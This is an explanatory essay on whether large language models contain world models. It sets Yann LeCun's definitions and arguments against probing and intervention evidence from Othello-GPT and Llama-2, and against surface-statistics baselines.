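# Do Large Language Models Have World Models? Yann LeCun's Denial and the Evidence from Interpretability

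## What does Yann LeCun deny about language models?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next token of text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Some researchers think it does this by learning a vast number of regularities in wording and little else. Others think no network could predict text about the world so accurately without some internal model of that world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes the second view and calls text "a projection of the world". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. She also cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether some text-only model could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

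Yann LeCun is the best-known doubter that language models have world models. He developed the convolutional networks behind much of computer vision, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he announced his departure in November 2025. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that has raised over $1 billion to build what he calls world models. This gives him a financial interest in the answer, but he was already arguing much the same thing in 2022, when he worked for Meta, which builds LLMs.

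The two camps often use "world model" for different things, so a good deal depends on what LeCun means by it.

### Looking inside a language model

An LLM takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. LeCun describes this loop in a March 2024 podcast interview, which the forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* excerpts.

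To turn text into probabilities, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Training, rather than the engineers, determines what these numbers represent. To find out whether they encode a particular fact, researchers use a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict the fact from the activations. A February 2024 blog post, *language models. world models*, describes the procedure. Researchers pick a layer, feed the model a series of inputs, such as city names, and store the activations each one produces. They pair each set of activations with the right answer, such as the city's latitude, then fit the probe on some of the pairs and test it on the rest.

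A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, ŷ = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and the fitting adjusts w and b. A nonlinear probe replaces the sum with a small neural network. It can find information that a weighted sum misses, but it can also compute part of the answer itself, in which case a high score reflects the probe more than the model.

For answers that fall into categories, such as whether a square on a game board is black, white or empty, researchers usually report accuracy. For quantities such as latitude they report R²:

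R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ is the probe's estimate and ȳ is the average of the true values. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. At 0.9, the probe's squared errors add up to a tenth of those from always predicting the average.

When a probe succeeds, the activations contain a state representation, which means someone can read the current state of a thing from them. The model may not use this representation, so researchers intervene to test whether it does. They edit the activations so that the probe reads a different state, such as a board with one piece flipped, and check whether the model's output changes to suit the edited board.

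### What LeCun means by a world model

In a lecture on 1 April 2026, LeCun defined a world model as one that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and can "predict the next state of the world that will result from this action" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In his slides for the lecture, *World Models* (2026), LeCun calls it a causal model and adds that it predicts in an abstract representation rather than predicting every detail of the outcome.

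In the 2026 interview *AI for the Real World*, LeCun gave the example of a pen balanced on a hand. The present state is a pen standing upright, steadied by fingers. If the imagined action is to let go, the predicted next state is a pen on its side. Nobody can say which way it will fall, and for most purposes nobody needs to. If the imagined action is to keep hold, the predicted next state is a pen still upright. A person who wants the pen to stay up can compare the two predictions and hold on, without having to drop it first. LeCun calls this planning, and he thinks it is what a world model is for. He says agents built on LLMs go straight from a situation to an action without comparing predictions.

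He had written the same idea as a formula in February 2024, when OpenAI's video generator Sora had set off an argument about world models. *language models. world models* reproduces it:

h(t) = Enc(x(t))

s(t+1) = Pred(h(t), s(t), z(t), a(t))

The observation x(t) is the sight of the pen. An encoder, Enc, turns it into a representation h(t). The predictor, Pred, combines h(t) with the previous estimate of the state, s(t), and the proposed action, a(t), which is letting go of the pen. The remaining input, z(t), is a latent variable representing whatever the observer does not know, in this case the direction of the fall. Running the predictor with many values of z gives a set of plausible outcomes in which the pen falls in different directions.

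In the same text, LeCun does call LLMs "a simplified special case" of this scheme, and he lists how they differ from the full version. The encoder does nothing, so h(t) is the raw input rather than a learned abstraction of it. The state is only a window of past inputs, and there is no action variable. The observations are discrete, and the predictor outputs a distribution over the next one, with z used only to pick a token from it. The missing action variable matters most, because under the definition he gave at Brown, the kind of world model he wants must be able to take in an imagined action.

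Someone could object that an LLM does have actions, namely tokens. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper written against LeCun, treats token sequences as states and adding a token as an action, so the next state is the old sequence with the new token at the end. This formally makes every LLM a world model. But everything the network has learned is used to choose the token, and the part that should predict consequences only appends it, which takes no learning. Dubois acknowledges that this part is trivial.

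Dubois's better point concerns the word "state". LeCun's formula describes the predictor's inputs and outputs but leaves open what it computes in between. A network whose state is formally a string of moves could still compute the board position in its middle layers, and Dubois cites experiments on Othello-GPT (a small network trained on game moves) and Meta's Llama-2 as evidence that networks do this sort of thing. If they do, LeCun's formula still holds, but "the state is a window of past inputs" is a poor description of what an LLM represents.

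Many experiments test only whether a network represents state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes a definition in terms of probes and explicitly leaves the effect of actions to future work. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network represents the robot's location on a simplified floor plan. The definition also requires that the representation not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. Because the definition leaves out the effect of actions, a network could meet it without meeting LeCun's.

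Mitchell borrows a scale from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, who ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier. LeCun wants a model that can handle this last kind of question, but he rejects the label "world simulator" because he wants the model to leave out most detail. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun distinguishes conditional world models, which take an intervention as input, from unconditional ones, which, like the orrery, predict how a system will evolve if left alone. Astronomers use unconditional models because they cannot intervene on the planets. LeCun therefore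 accepts a sense of "world model" that involves no actions, and in that sense his denial that LLMs have world models is much harder to sustain by definition alone.

### Three separate arguments

LeCun gives three reasons for thinking that text is not enough. He tends to run them together, but each could fail without the others.

LeCun's argument from bandwidth is that language carries too little information. He made it at length in a *Noema* essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning. *AI and the limits of language* (Browning and LeCun, 2022) calls language "a very low-bandwidth method for transmitting information". Language is good at describing discrete objects, their properties and their relations, but bad at describing irregular shapes, motion, and the small adjustments of balance that surfing requires. Even plain sentences require knowledge that the words do not supply. For example, "the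 box was in the pen" makes sense only to a reader who can tell whether a playpen or a writing pen is meant. In the 2024 podcast, LeCun said that a machine could probably build a world model by prediction, but his answer on whether it could do so by predicting words was "most probably no", because the information is not there.

That claim is about quantity, so a single sentence is the wrong unit for judging it. One sentence conveys little, but an LLM trains on trillions of them, and Browning and LeCun themselves describe how it uses surrounding text to recover the background that any single sentence leaves out. LeCun has tried to estimate whether trillions of sentences are still too few.

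If LeCun's argument from grounding is right, no amount of text alone can produce intelligence. Grounding is a connection between symbols and what they stand for, made through perception or action, and LeCun told Fridman that intelligence cannot appear without it. On his view, people understand each other's abstract talk because they share a great deal of low-level experience of objects and bodies, which LLMs lack. The 2022 essay compares LLMs to students who have picked up their professors' jargon; their knowledge "begins and ends with more words". LeCun conceded to Fridman that a simulated environment would do in place of physical reality, so he thinks intelligence requires contact with something that text describes, but not a body. He also said that philosophers are split on the question, and he offers the grounding premise more as the side he takes than as something he has shown.

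His remaining argument is about engineering. Next-token prediction works because the vocabulary is finite, so a network can list a probability for each token. It cannot do that for video because there are too many possible frames. Even for grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible images has about 24,000 digits. LeCun gives the example of a camera panning round a room. A system might predict that a wall will come into view, but it has no way to predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. He says he spent about ten years trying to train networks to predict video pixel by pixel, and failed. He told Manyika that cutting the frames into small squares and treating those as tokens "doesn't work that well" either. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns a representation that leaves out the unpredictable details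 and makes predictions within that representation.

If all of that is true, it would show that the LLM approach does not carry over to cameras and sensors, which is a serious matter for anyone building robots, but it would show nothing about what a network learns from text. The argument is relevant to LeCun's forecast that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence. It has little bearing on whether an LLM represents the state of a game board or the location of a city.

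### The four-year-old and the internet

LeCun compares how much text an LLM is trained on with how much a child sees by the age of four. He has made this comparison for years, and his numbers have changed a lot. The table compares the slides from his March 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), with those from Brown two years later.

| | Harvard, March 2024 | Brown, April 2026 |
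|---|---|---|
| Training text, tokens | 1 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Training text, bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Visual data, bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Vision divided by text | about 55 | about 1.2 |

The arithmetic is correct in both columns. Sixteen thousand hours is 57.6 million seconds, which gives just over 10¹⁵ bytes at 20 megabytes per second and just over 10¹⁴ at 2 megabytes per second. The child's lead over the LLM shrank by a factor of about 45. LeCun's lower figure for the optic nerve accounts for a factor of 10, and larger training sets and a higher count of bytes per token account for the other factor of 4.5.

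The lower figure looks more accurate. *Highlights* checks the 2024 number against an estimate of 8.75 megabits per second per eye, or about 2 megabytes per second for the pair. That estimate comes from an answer on a question-and-answer site, which is a weak authority, but it agrees with the rate LeCun now uses. The two rates have also been mixed up. The Decoder's account of a December 2025 debate between LeCun and Adam Brown, a physicist at Google, gives 20 megabytes per second and a total of 10¹⁴ bytes, but that rate would yield ten times that total. By November 2026 LeCun was using the lower rate. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview clip, quotes him as giving 2 megabytes per second and about 100 terabytes on each side.

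The revision seriously weakens the argument from bandwidth. In 2024 LeCun could say that a child had taken in fifty times more data than an LLM, and that text therefore supplied too little. Now that the totals are roughly equal, the amount of data can no longer explain why the child understands falling objects and the LLM, as he believes, does not. He has not changed his conclusion, which suggests that it never depended on the ratio. He can still say that the supply of text is running out and the supply of video is not. The training set in the clip is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, while 16,000 hours of video is, by the count on his slides, what people upload to YouTube in half an hour.

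Both versions face an older objection that raw bytes do not measure useful information. English is so predictable that it carries only about one bit per character. At five letters to a word, the 2 × 10¹³ words on the Brown slides would compress to about 10¹³ bytes, roughly a seventh of LeCun's figure. Vision is redundant too, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next, and *Highlights* suggests that its real information content may be orders of magnitude lower. Nobody in this exchange has a firm estimate of how far vision would compress, so the true ratio could favour either side. The raw count also conflicts with LeCun's case for JEPA. He argues that a good model should discard most of what reaches the eye, including carpet texture, but his 10¹⁴ bytes include those details.

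### "Completely helpless" or merely shallow?

LeCun's wording on how much LLMs understand varies, sometimes within one sentence. The 2022 essay is the mildest. In it, Browning and LeCun call the understanding of LLMs "shallow" but say that learning to predict words "brings with it some genuine understanding", and they see little point in arguing over the word. They rule out that a machine could come close to human intelligence by learning from language alone, even if it were trained "until the heat death of the universe".

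In March 2024 he told Fridman that LLMs either cannot understand the world, remember, reason and plan, or can do so only "in a very primitive way". In his Harvard slides from the same month, he wrote that they have a "limited world model" but "don't know how the world works". By May he had dropped the qualification. Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence* quotes him telling the *Financial Times* that LLMs "do not understand the physical world". In the December 2025 debate, according to the summary *Do LLMs Understand?*, he answered "sort of" when the moderator asked whether LLMs understand meaning. At Brown in April 2026, he called AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

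LeCun's wording seems to depend on the question, with no steady drift in either direction. When asked about language and meaning, he usually grants LLMs some understanding. When asked about the physical world, and especially about the results of actions, he usually grants them none. *AI for the Real World* describes them as "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of what they do. The "limited world model" on the Harvard slide is an exception. The difference matters for testing his claims. One clear counterexample would refute the claim that LLMs have no understanding of the physical world. The claim that their understanding is superficial is much harder to refute, because LeCun has not said how much depth would be enough to disprove it.

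His most recent statements are closer to the weaker version. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said there are limits to how well LLMs understand the real world, but that they do excellent work in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. He said the physical world is much less predictable, and that a machine that acts in it must learn physical laws and causes and predict the effects of its actions. In the clip that IT之家 reported on 30 November, he repeated that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

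## What did probes find inside Othello-GPT and Llama-2?

The experiments that started this debate date from 2022 and 2023 and used two very different networks. Othello-GPT is a small network trained only on moves from a board game, while Llama-2 is an LLM that Meta trained on about two trillion tokens of text. Researchers found state representations in both, but they tested much more thoroughly whether Othello-GPT uses them.

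### Reading the board from the moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs turn the player's colour, and when neither player can move, whoever has more discs wins.

One move in Othello can change the colour of discs several squares away. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but a reader has to replay the game to learn the colours of the discs.

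Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move from such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the center, which are filled at the start. The network began with random weights, and nobody gave it the rules or told it that C4 is next to B4. It trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it could learn which moves are legal but not which are good. A second version trained on games drawn from a collection of about 140,000 played by humans.

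The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time on games it had not seen, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained the network without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained a separate nonlinear probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it from the activations as black, white or empty. Probes trained on activations after the seventh layer were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

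The untrained network is an important control for a possibility raised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, that the probe computed the board and the network did not. An untrained network's activations also carry information about the moves, so a probe that could replay a game from that information should have done well there too. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, since training might leave the moves in a form that makes the board easier for the probe to compute.

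Linear probes did badly. Their lowest error rate on the trained network was 20.4%, not much better than the rate of about 27% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did so in an essentially nonlinear way.

### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board that the probes had found, Li and colleagues intervened as follows:

1. They gave the network a partial game and let it compute as far as the fourth layer.
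2. They chose one square and a new state for it, such as a black disc on E6 in place of a white one. Call the resulting board B′.
3. They adjusted the activations x for the latest move until the probe read B′. Each adjustment was x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's reading p(x) is from B′ and α sets the size of the step. Training a probe changes the probe to fit the activations, but here the probe stayed fixed and the activations changed.
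4. They let the network compute the next layer, edited that too, and carried on to the last layer. One edit was not enough, because later layers also draw on the activations for earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. In one example, the layer after the first edit put the original disc back.
5. They took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on B′, and counted errors. An error was either a legal move missing from the list or an illegal one on it.

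Across 1,000 test cases, the unedited network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against B′. After the intervention, the average was 0.12.

In those cases, B′ was a board that could occur in a legal game, so the edit might merely have pushed the activations towards those of another familiar game, for which the network had already learned the usual continuations. Li and colleagues therefore ran another 1,000 cases in which no legal game could reach B′, so nothing in the training data paired that board with a next move. The errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is hard to explain unless the network works out legal moves from the represented board.

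They also edited each square in turn to see which ones affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense if predicting a good player's move depends on more than legality.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

It was odd that the linear probes failed when the edits worked so well. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found that the probes failed because Li and colleagues had trained them to classify discs as black or white, while the network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) presents the evidence.

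Two moves show why this makes a linear probe for colour fail. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which turns D5 black. White replies with E6, which turns E5 white.

| Square | After black's C5 (white to move) | After white's E6 (black to move) |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, "theirs" | black, "mine" |
| E5 | black, "theirs" | white, "theirs" |

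The label on D4 changes even though the disc stays black, while the disc on E5 changes colour and keeps the same label. Working out a disc's colour from its label therefore requires knowing whose turn it is.

Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then m × p, with +1 meaning black. A linear probe would need a weighted sum am + bp + k that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when m and p are equal. Adding the sums for the two such cases cancels a and b and leaves 2k, so k must be positive. A disc is white when m and p differ, and the same addition shows that k must be negative, so no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which would explain why it succeeded.

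Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes for colour were at most 75.0% accurate. A probe that could tell empty squares from occupied ones but had to guess the colour would do about as well. If about 53% of squares are empty over a whole game and half the guesses on the rest are right, its accuracy would be about 76%. When the researchers trained linear probes on "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose to 99.6%. A weighted sum cannot replay a game of Othello, so this result also makes it much less likely that the probe was computing the board state itself rather than reading it from the network.

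The encoding makes sense in hindsight because Othello's rules are the same for both players, so a network that labels discs "mine" and "theirs" needs only one version of the rules.

The new labels also made interventions simpler. At each layer, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector from the linear probe to the activations, pointing towards "mine", "theirs" or "empty". This worked at least as well as the older method, which adjusted the activations step by step.

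| Average errors | No edit | Step-by-step edit | Added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

They also saw part of how the network builds up the board. It represents empty squares first, and partway through the first layer a linear probe could tell them from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, draw only on the current player's moves, and others only on the opponent's. A linear probe could also identify which discs the latest move had flipped.

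The board does not explain everything the network does. From about halfway through the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use a shortcut, since late in the game few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But they found that editing the board still worked on late positions, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without an edit. The network may use both methods, or it may start with the shortcut and then use the board to correct the result.

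### Places and dates in Llama-2

Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and Li and colleagues could only hope that their methods would carry over to natural language. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried something similar on a real LLM, Llama-2. They took "world model" literally and looked for a map of the world inside it.

Linear probes, fitted to the activations at the last token of tens of thousands of names, predict where each place is or when each event happened. The table gives the probes' R² on names not used to fit them.

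| Dataset | Entries | Quantity predicted | R², 7B model | R², 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
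| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The 70B model (70 billion parameters) did better than the 7B model (7 billion) on every dataset. Nonlinear probes improved the scores only slightly, raising the 70B model's from 0.91 to 0.93 on world places. Scores were by far the lowest on the New York City dataset, which consists largely of obscure schools, bridges and housing projects. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected a low score there. Some of any score may come from the wording of the names alone, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later estimated how much.

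Gurnee and Tegmark worried that a probe could score well even if Llama-2 had no map. If the model represented only which country a place is in, the probe could learn from its training examples that French places lie at about 46 degrees north and Kenyan ones near the equator. It would then score well by putting every place at the centre of its country, even though the countries' locations would be stored in the probe and not in the model.

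To test for this, they fitted probes with a whole country left out and then asked for places in that country. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They measured error as the share of other names that the probe placed closer to the right answer than the correct name, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For world places in the 70B model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The error rose from 0.12 to 0.19 for US states and from 0.26 to 0.43, not far from chance, for New York boroughs.

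The probes usually put a missing country in roughly the right direction from the rest of the world but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model itself represents location. They admit that the model might instead have a hierarchy of regions that do not follow national borders. The probes did much better on dates, with the error for historical figures rising only from 0.115 to 0.119, but that test is easier because a missing century usually has known centuries on both sides and the probe only has to interpolate between them.

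They also looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found "space neurons" and "time neurons", whose activity follows the location or date of whatever the model is reading about. In the 7B model, one time neuron's activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Nobody had trained these neurons to track dates or places, so they are better evidence than a fitted probe that the information is present in a form the model can use.

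There is less evidence that the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed that time neuron at different values while the model completed a sentence giving the year a work was written. They tried this with one song, one film and one book, and could change the predicted decade for all three. They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten positions in a set of Wikipedia articles where each change worsened the model's predictions most. For one space neuron, these were mostly codes for types of climate. For the other, they included several sentences ending in "Europe", such as one about Mount Etna being among the tallest active volcanoes there.

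The Othello experiments are much stronger on this point. They had thousands of test cases, and the rules fixed the right answer for each in advance. The comparable experiment on Llama-2 would be to move Paris to Poland in the activations and check whether the model's answers about distances, neighbouring cities and climate all changed to match. Gurnee and Tegmark ran no such experiment, and they ran their causal tests only on the 7B model, although the 70B model had the best probe scores.

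Othello-GPT also has to work out a new board after every move, while Llama-2 only has to recall fixed facts from training, such as where Paris is. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that their representations "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right", and conjecture that such a model might be built on them. Their result therefore counts against the view that LLMs learn only about words, but it barely addresses LeCun's main complaint, which is about predicting the effects of actions.

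### What later work adds

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Llama-2. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on language gave no clear advantage and often made the models worse.

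Yuan and Søgaard also fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and found that the activations were then similar. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but that seems too generous. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games, models with that much training still chose illegal moves roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Similar activations also do not show that the models share a representation of the board.

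In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small networks on two sets of rules at once. In one variant of the game, only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line change colour, while in another, trapped discs disappear. The same moves can therefore lead to different boards. Edits based on a probe from one game worked nearly as well on the other's board, so the networks did not keep a separate representation for each game.

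A few components in the fourth and fifth layers determined which game's rules the network followed where the rules disagreed. Chawla and colleagues tested this on openings that could belong to either standard Othello or the first variant, looking only at moves legal in just one of the two games. The network gave standard Othello's moves 48% of the probability. Editing those components could raise that share to 68% or cut it to 1%.

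*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) re-examines the original Othello-GPT. A linear probe for the whole board has 192 separate directions, three for each square. The paper shows that these can be built from one set of components for the squares and another for what is on them. The resulting probe is 99% accurate with little more than half as many parameters. The components for the squares form a curved sheet on which the board's rows and columns are visible. Changing several squares at once still gave almost no errors, but the researchers tried many edit strengths for each test case, which makes a low error easier to reach.

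There has been less progress on real LLMs. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the geographic probing to LLMs with further tuning and reports that location is most precise in the later layers. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Llama-3.2 short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes could read the relation between the objects almost perfectly, which is not surprising because the description states it.

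In a more interesting test, Tehenan and colleagues intervened by adding a vector for a different relation, then asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the new relation 74.3% of the time overall, ranging from 100% for "above", "below" and "left" to 5% for "behind". Matches were judged by the word the model produced, so the vector may have changed the model's representation of the scene or may simply have made that word more likely. To distinguish these, researchers would have to ask a question whose answer depends on the new layout but doesn't use the word, such as which object would get wet first in the rain. The experiment also covered only objects at rest.

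## Could surface statistics explain what the probes found?

In October 2023 Max Tegmark announced the Llama-2 results on social media, writing that LLMs "aren't mere stochastic parrots" and that Llama-2 "quite literally" contains a model of the world. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, introduced the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together according to how often they occur together in its training text, without regard to what they mean.

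Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, drew a similar conclusion from Othello-GPT. In *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023), he called it "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models". He acknowledged that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding, but was comfortable saying that LLMs understand the world to some extent. He had little doubt that models trained on human text build world models too. For this he cited a different kind of evidence, that a model tuned to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages.

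The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the Llama-2 results but rejected the conclusion drawn from them. People mention Dallas and Austin together in sentences about Texas, so any method that tracks which words occur together will tend to put the two cities near each other. Researchers had recovered rough geography from text in 2009 and 2017 with much simpler tools. Marcus argued that a correlation with location "is no substitute for a map", because people can use a map to answer questions nobody has asked before.

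His co-author Ernest Davis proposed a test based on the published plot of world places, which puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. He would ask the model how far one of them is from a correctly placed city. If the answer doesn't reflect the position in the Atlantic, he reasoned, the model isn't using the map, and he said he would bet "very long odds" on that outcome. The idea is sound, but this version would be hard to interpret. The probe may have misread a location that the model represents correctly, in which case a right answer wouldn't be evidence against the map. Moving Paris to Poland in the activations, an experiment that Gurnee and Tegmark did not run, would avoid this problem.

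Marcus and LeCun are both sceptics, but for different reasons. LeCun thinks text is the wrong input and wants networks that learn from video and action. Marcus wants explicit, structured models that a program can query, and he blames their absence for LLMs' factual errors. His argument doesn't depend on the input being text, so he would presumably object just as much to a network that had learned only correlations from video.

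### What the names give away

The simplest statistical explanation is that a place's name reveals where it is. Llama-2 received some of the US place names in forms such as "Iowa's Dallas County", which give a probe the state directly.

Garg measured how much the spelling of the names alone could predict. He broke each name into runs of two to four characters, counted them, and trained ordinary predictors on the counts without using a language model. He kept the original probes' split between training and test names. The best predictor's R² is the baseline a probe must beat to show that the model's activations add anything.

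He then worked out how much of the remaining room the probe covers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. Garg could not estimate it for names, so he set it to 1. For world places and the 70B model, spelling alone scores 0.61, about two-thirds of the published 0.91, but the probe also recovers (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.77 of what spelling leaves unexplained.

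| Dataset | Floor (R²) | Share recovered, 7B | Share recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

For New York City, spelling accounts for the models' full scores. The 7B model's score of 0.22 is below the floor, and the 70B model's 0.36 is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Many of the names contain a borough or a number, and the larger model may score higher because it uses these cues better. These scores are therefore not evidence of a city-level map.

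The evidence from dates is strongest for songs, films and books, possibly because no creator appears in both the training and test sets, so a predictor cannot learn the style of one author's titles and reuse it. The evidence is weakest for headlines. With the 7B model, the probe explains only about a fifth of what spelling leaves unexplained, perhaps because fragments of a headline are enough to identify people and events that were in the news at a particular time.

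### A board without flips

Garg ran the same check on Othello-GPT. The floor predictor uses which player placed each disc and how long ago, but doesn't compute which discs later changed colour. It classifies 80% of squares correctly, compared with 46% for always giving the most common answer. The ceiling is 1 in this case because the moves determine the board.

His linear probe for black, white and empty reached only 74%, and the best linear probe that Li and colleagues trained for colour reached just under 80%. Neither beat the floor, the accuracy of a predictor that ignores flips, so neither score is evidence that the network tracked them. The linear probe for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" reached 99%, against a floor of 81%. That is 92% of the way from the floor to the ceiling, so a predictor that ignores flips cannot explain it.

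Garg's nonlinear probe for colour was 89% accurate, which closed 45% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. That share is probably too low, because he trained on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did. Their nonlinear probes were over 98% accurate, which would have closed about 90% of the gap from the same floor.

A better predictor could raise the floor and so lower the share recovered, although setting the ceiling to 1 for names already lowers it. Garg therefore treats the shares for Llama-2 as approximate. On Othello, a predictor that guessed at flips by rule of thumb would raise the floor above 80%. The method cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

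For places, the spelling-only baseline leaves out word co-occurrence, the kind of surface statistics Marcus's objection is about. A predictor that uses only spelling can learn that names ending in "-ville" tend to be in certain countries, but it can't learn which words appear near "Lyon" in a billion sentences.

### Geography from word associations

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the surface-statistics explanation on the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had used. He replaced Llama-2's activations with static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of 300 numbers computed from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. He averaged the lists for the words in each name and fitted the same kind of linear probe to the averages.

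The averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with 0.42 to 0.57, depending on the embedding, which is no better than Garg's spelling floor. But averaging the vectors for "San" and "Jose" represents the city poorly, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, each fitted to predict the words around links to its article. The table compares them on the same test items.

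| | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

On year of death, the article vectors score so close to Llama-2 that Barenholtz could not reliably tell them apart. The article vectors have an advantage, since each is already matched to the right person or place, while Llama-2 has to work that out from the name. Even so, their scores support Marcus's point that a probe can find geography in a system that only records word associations. Marcus also doubted that LLMs do this any better than older methods, but Llama-2's typical error on places is less than a third of that for the article vectors.

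Barenholtz also looked at which words carry the information. Places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and places further west are closer to the names of American universities. Southern places are closer to "dengue". Together these words sort places roughly by region, though none of them is a coordinate.

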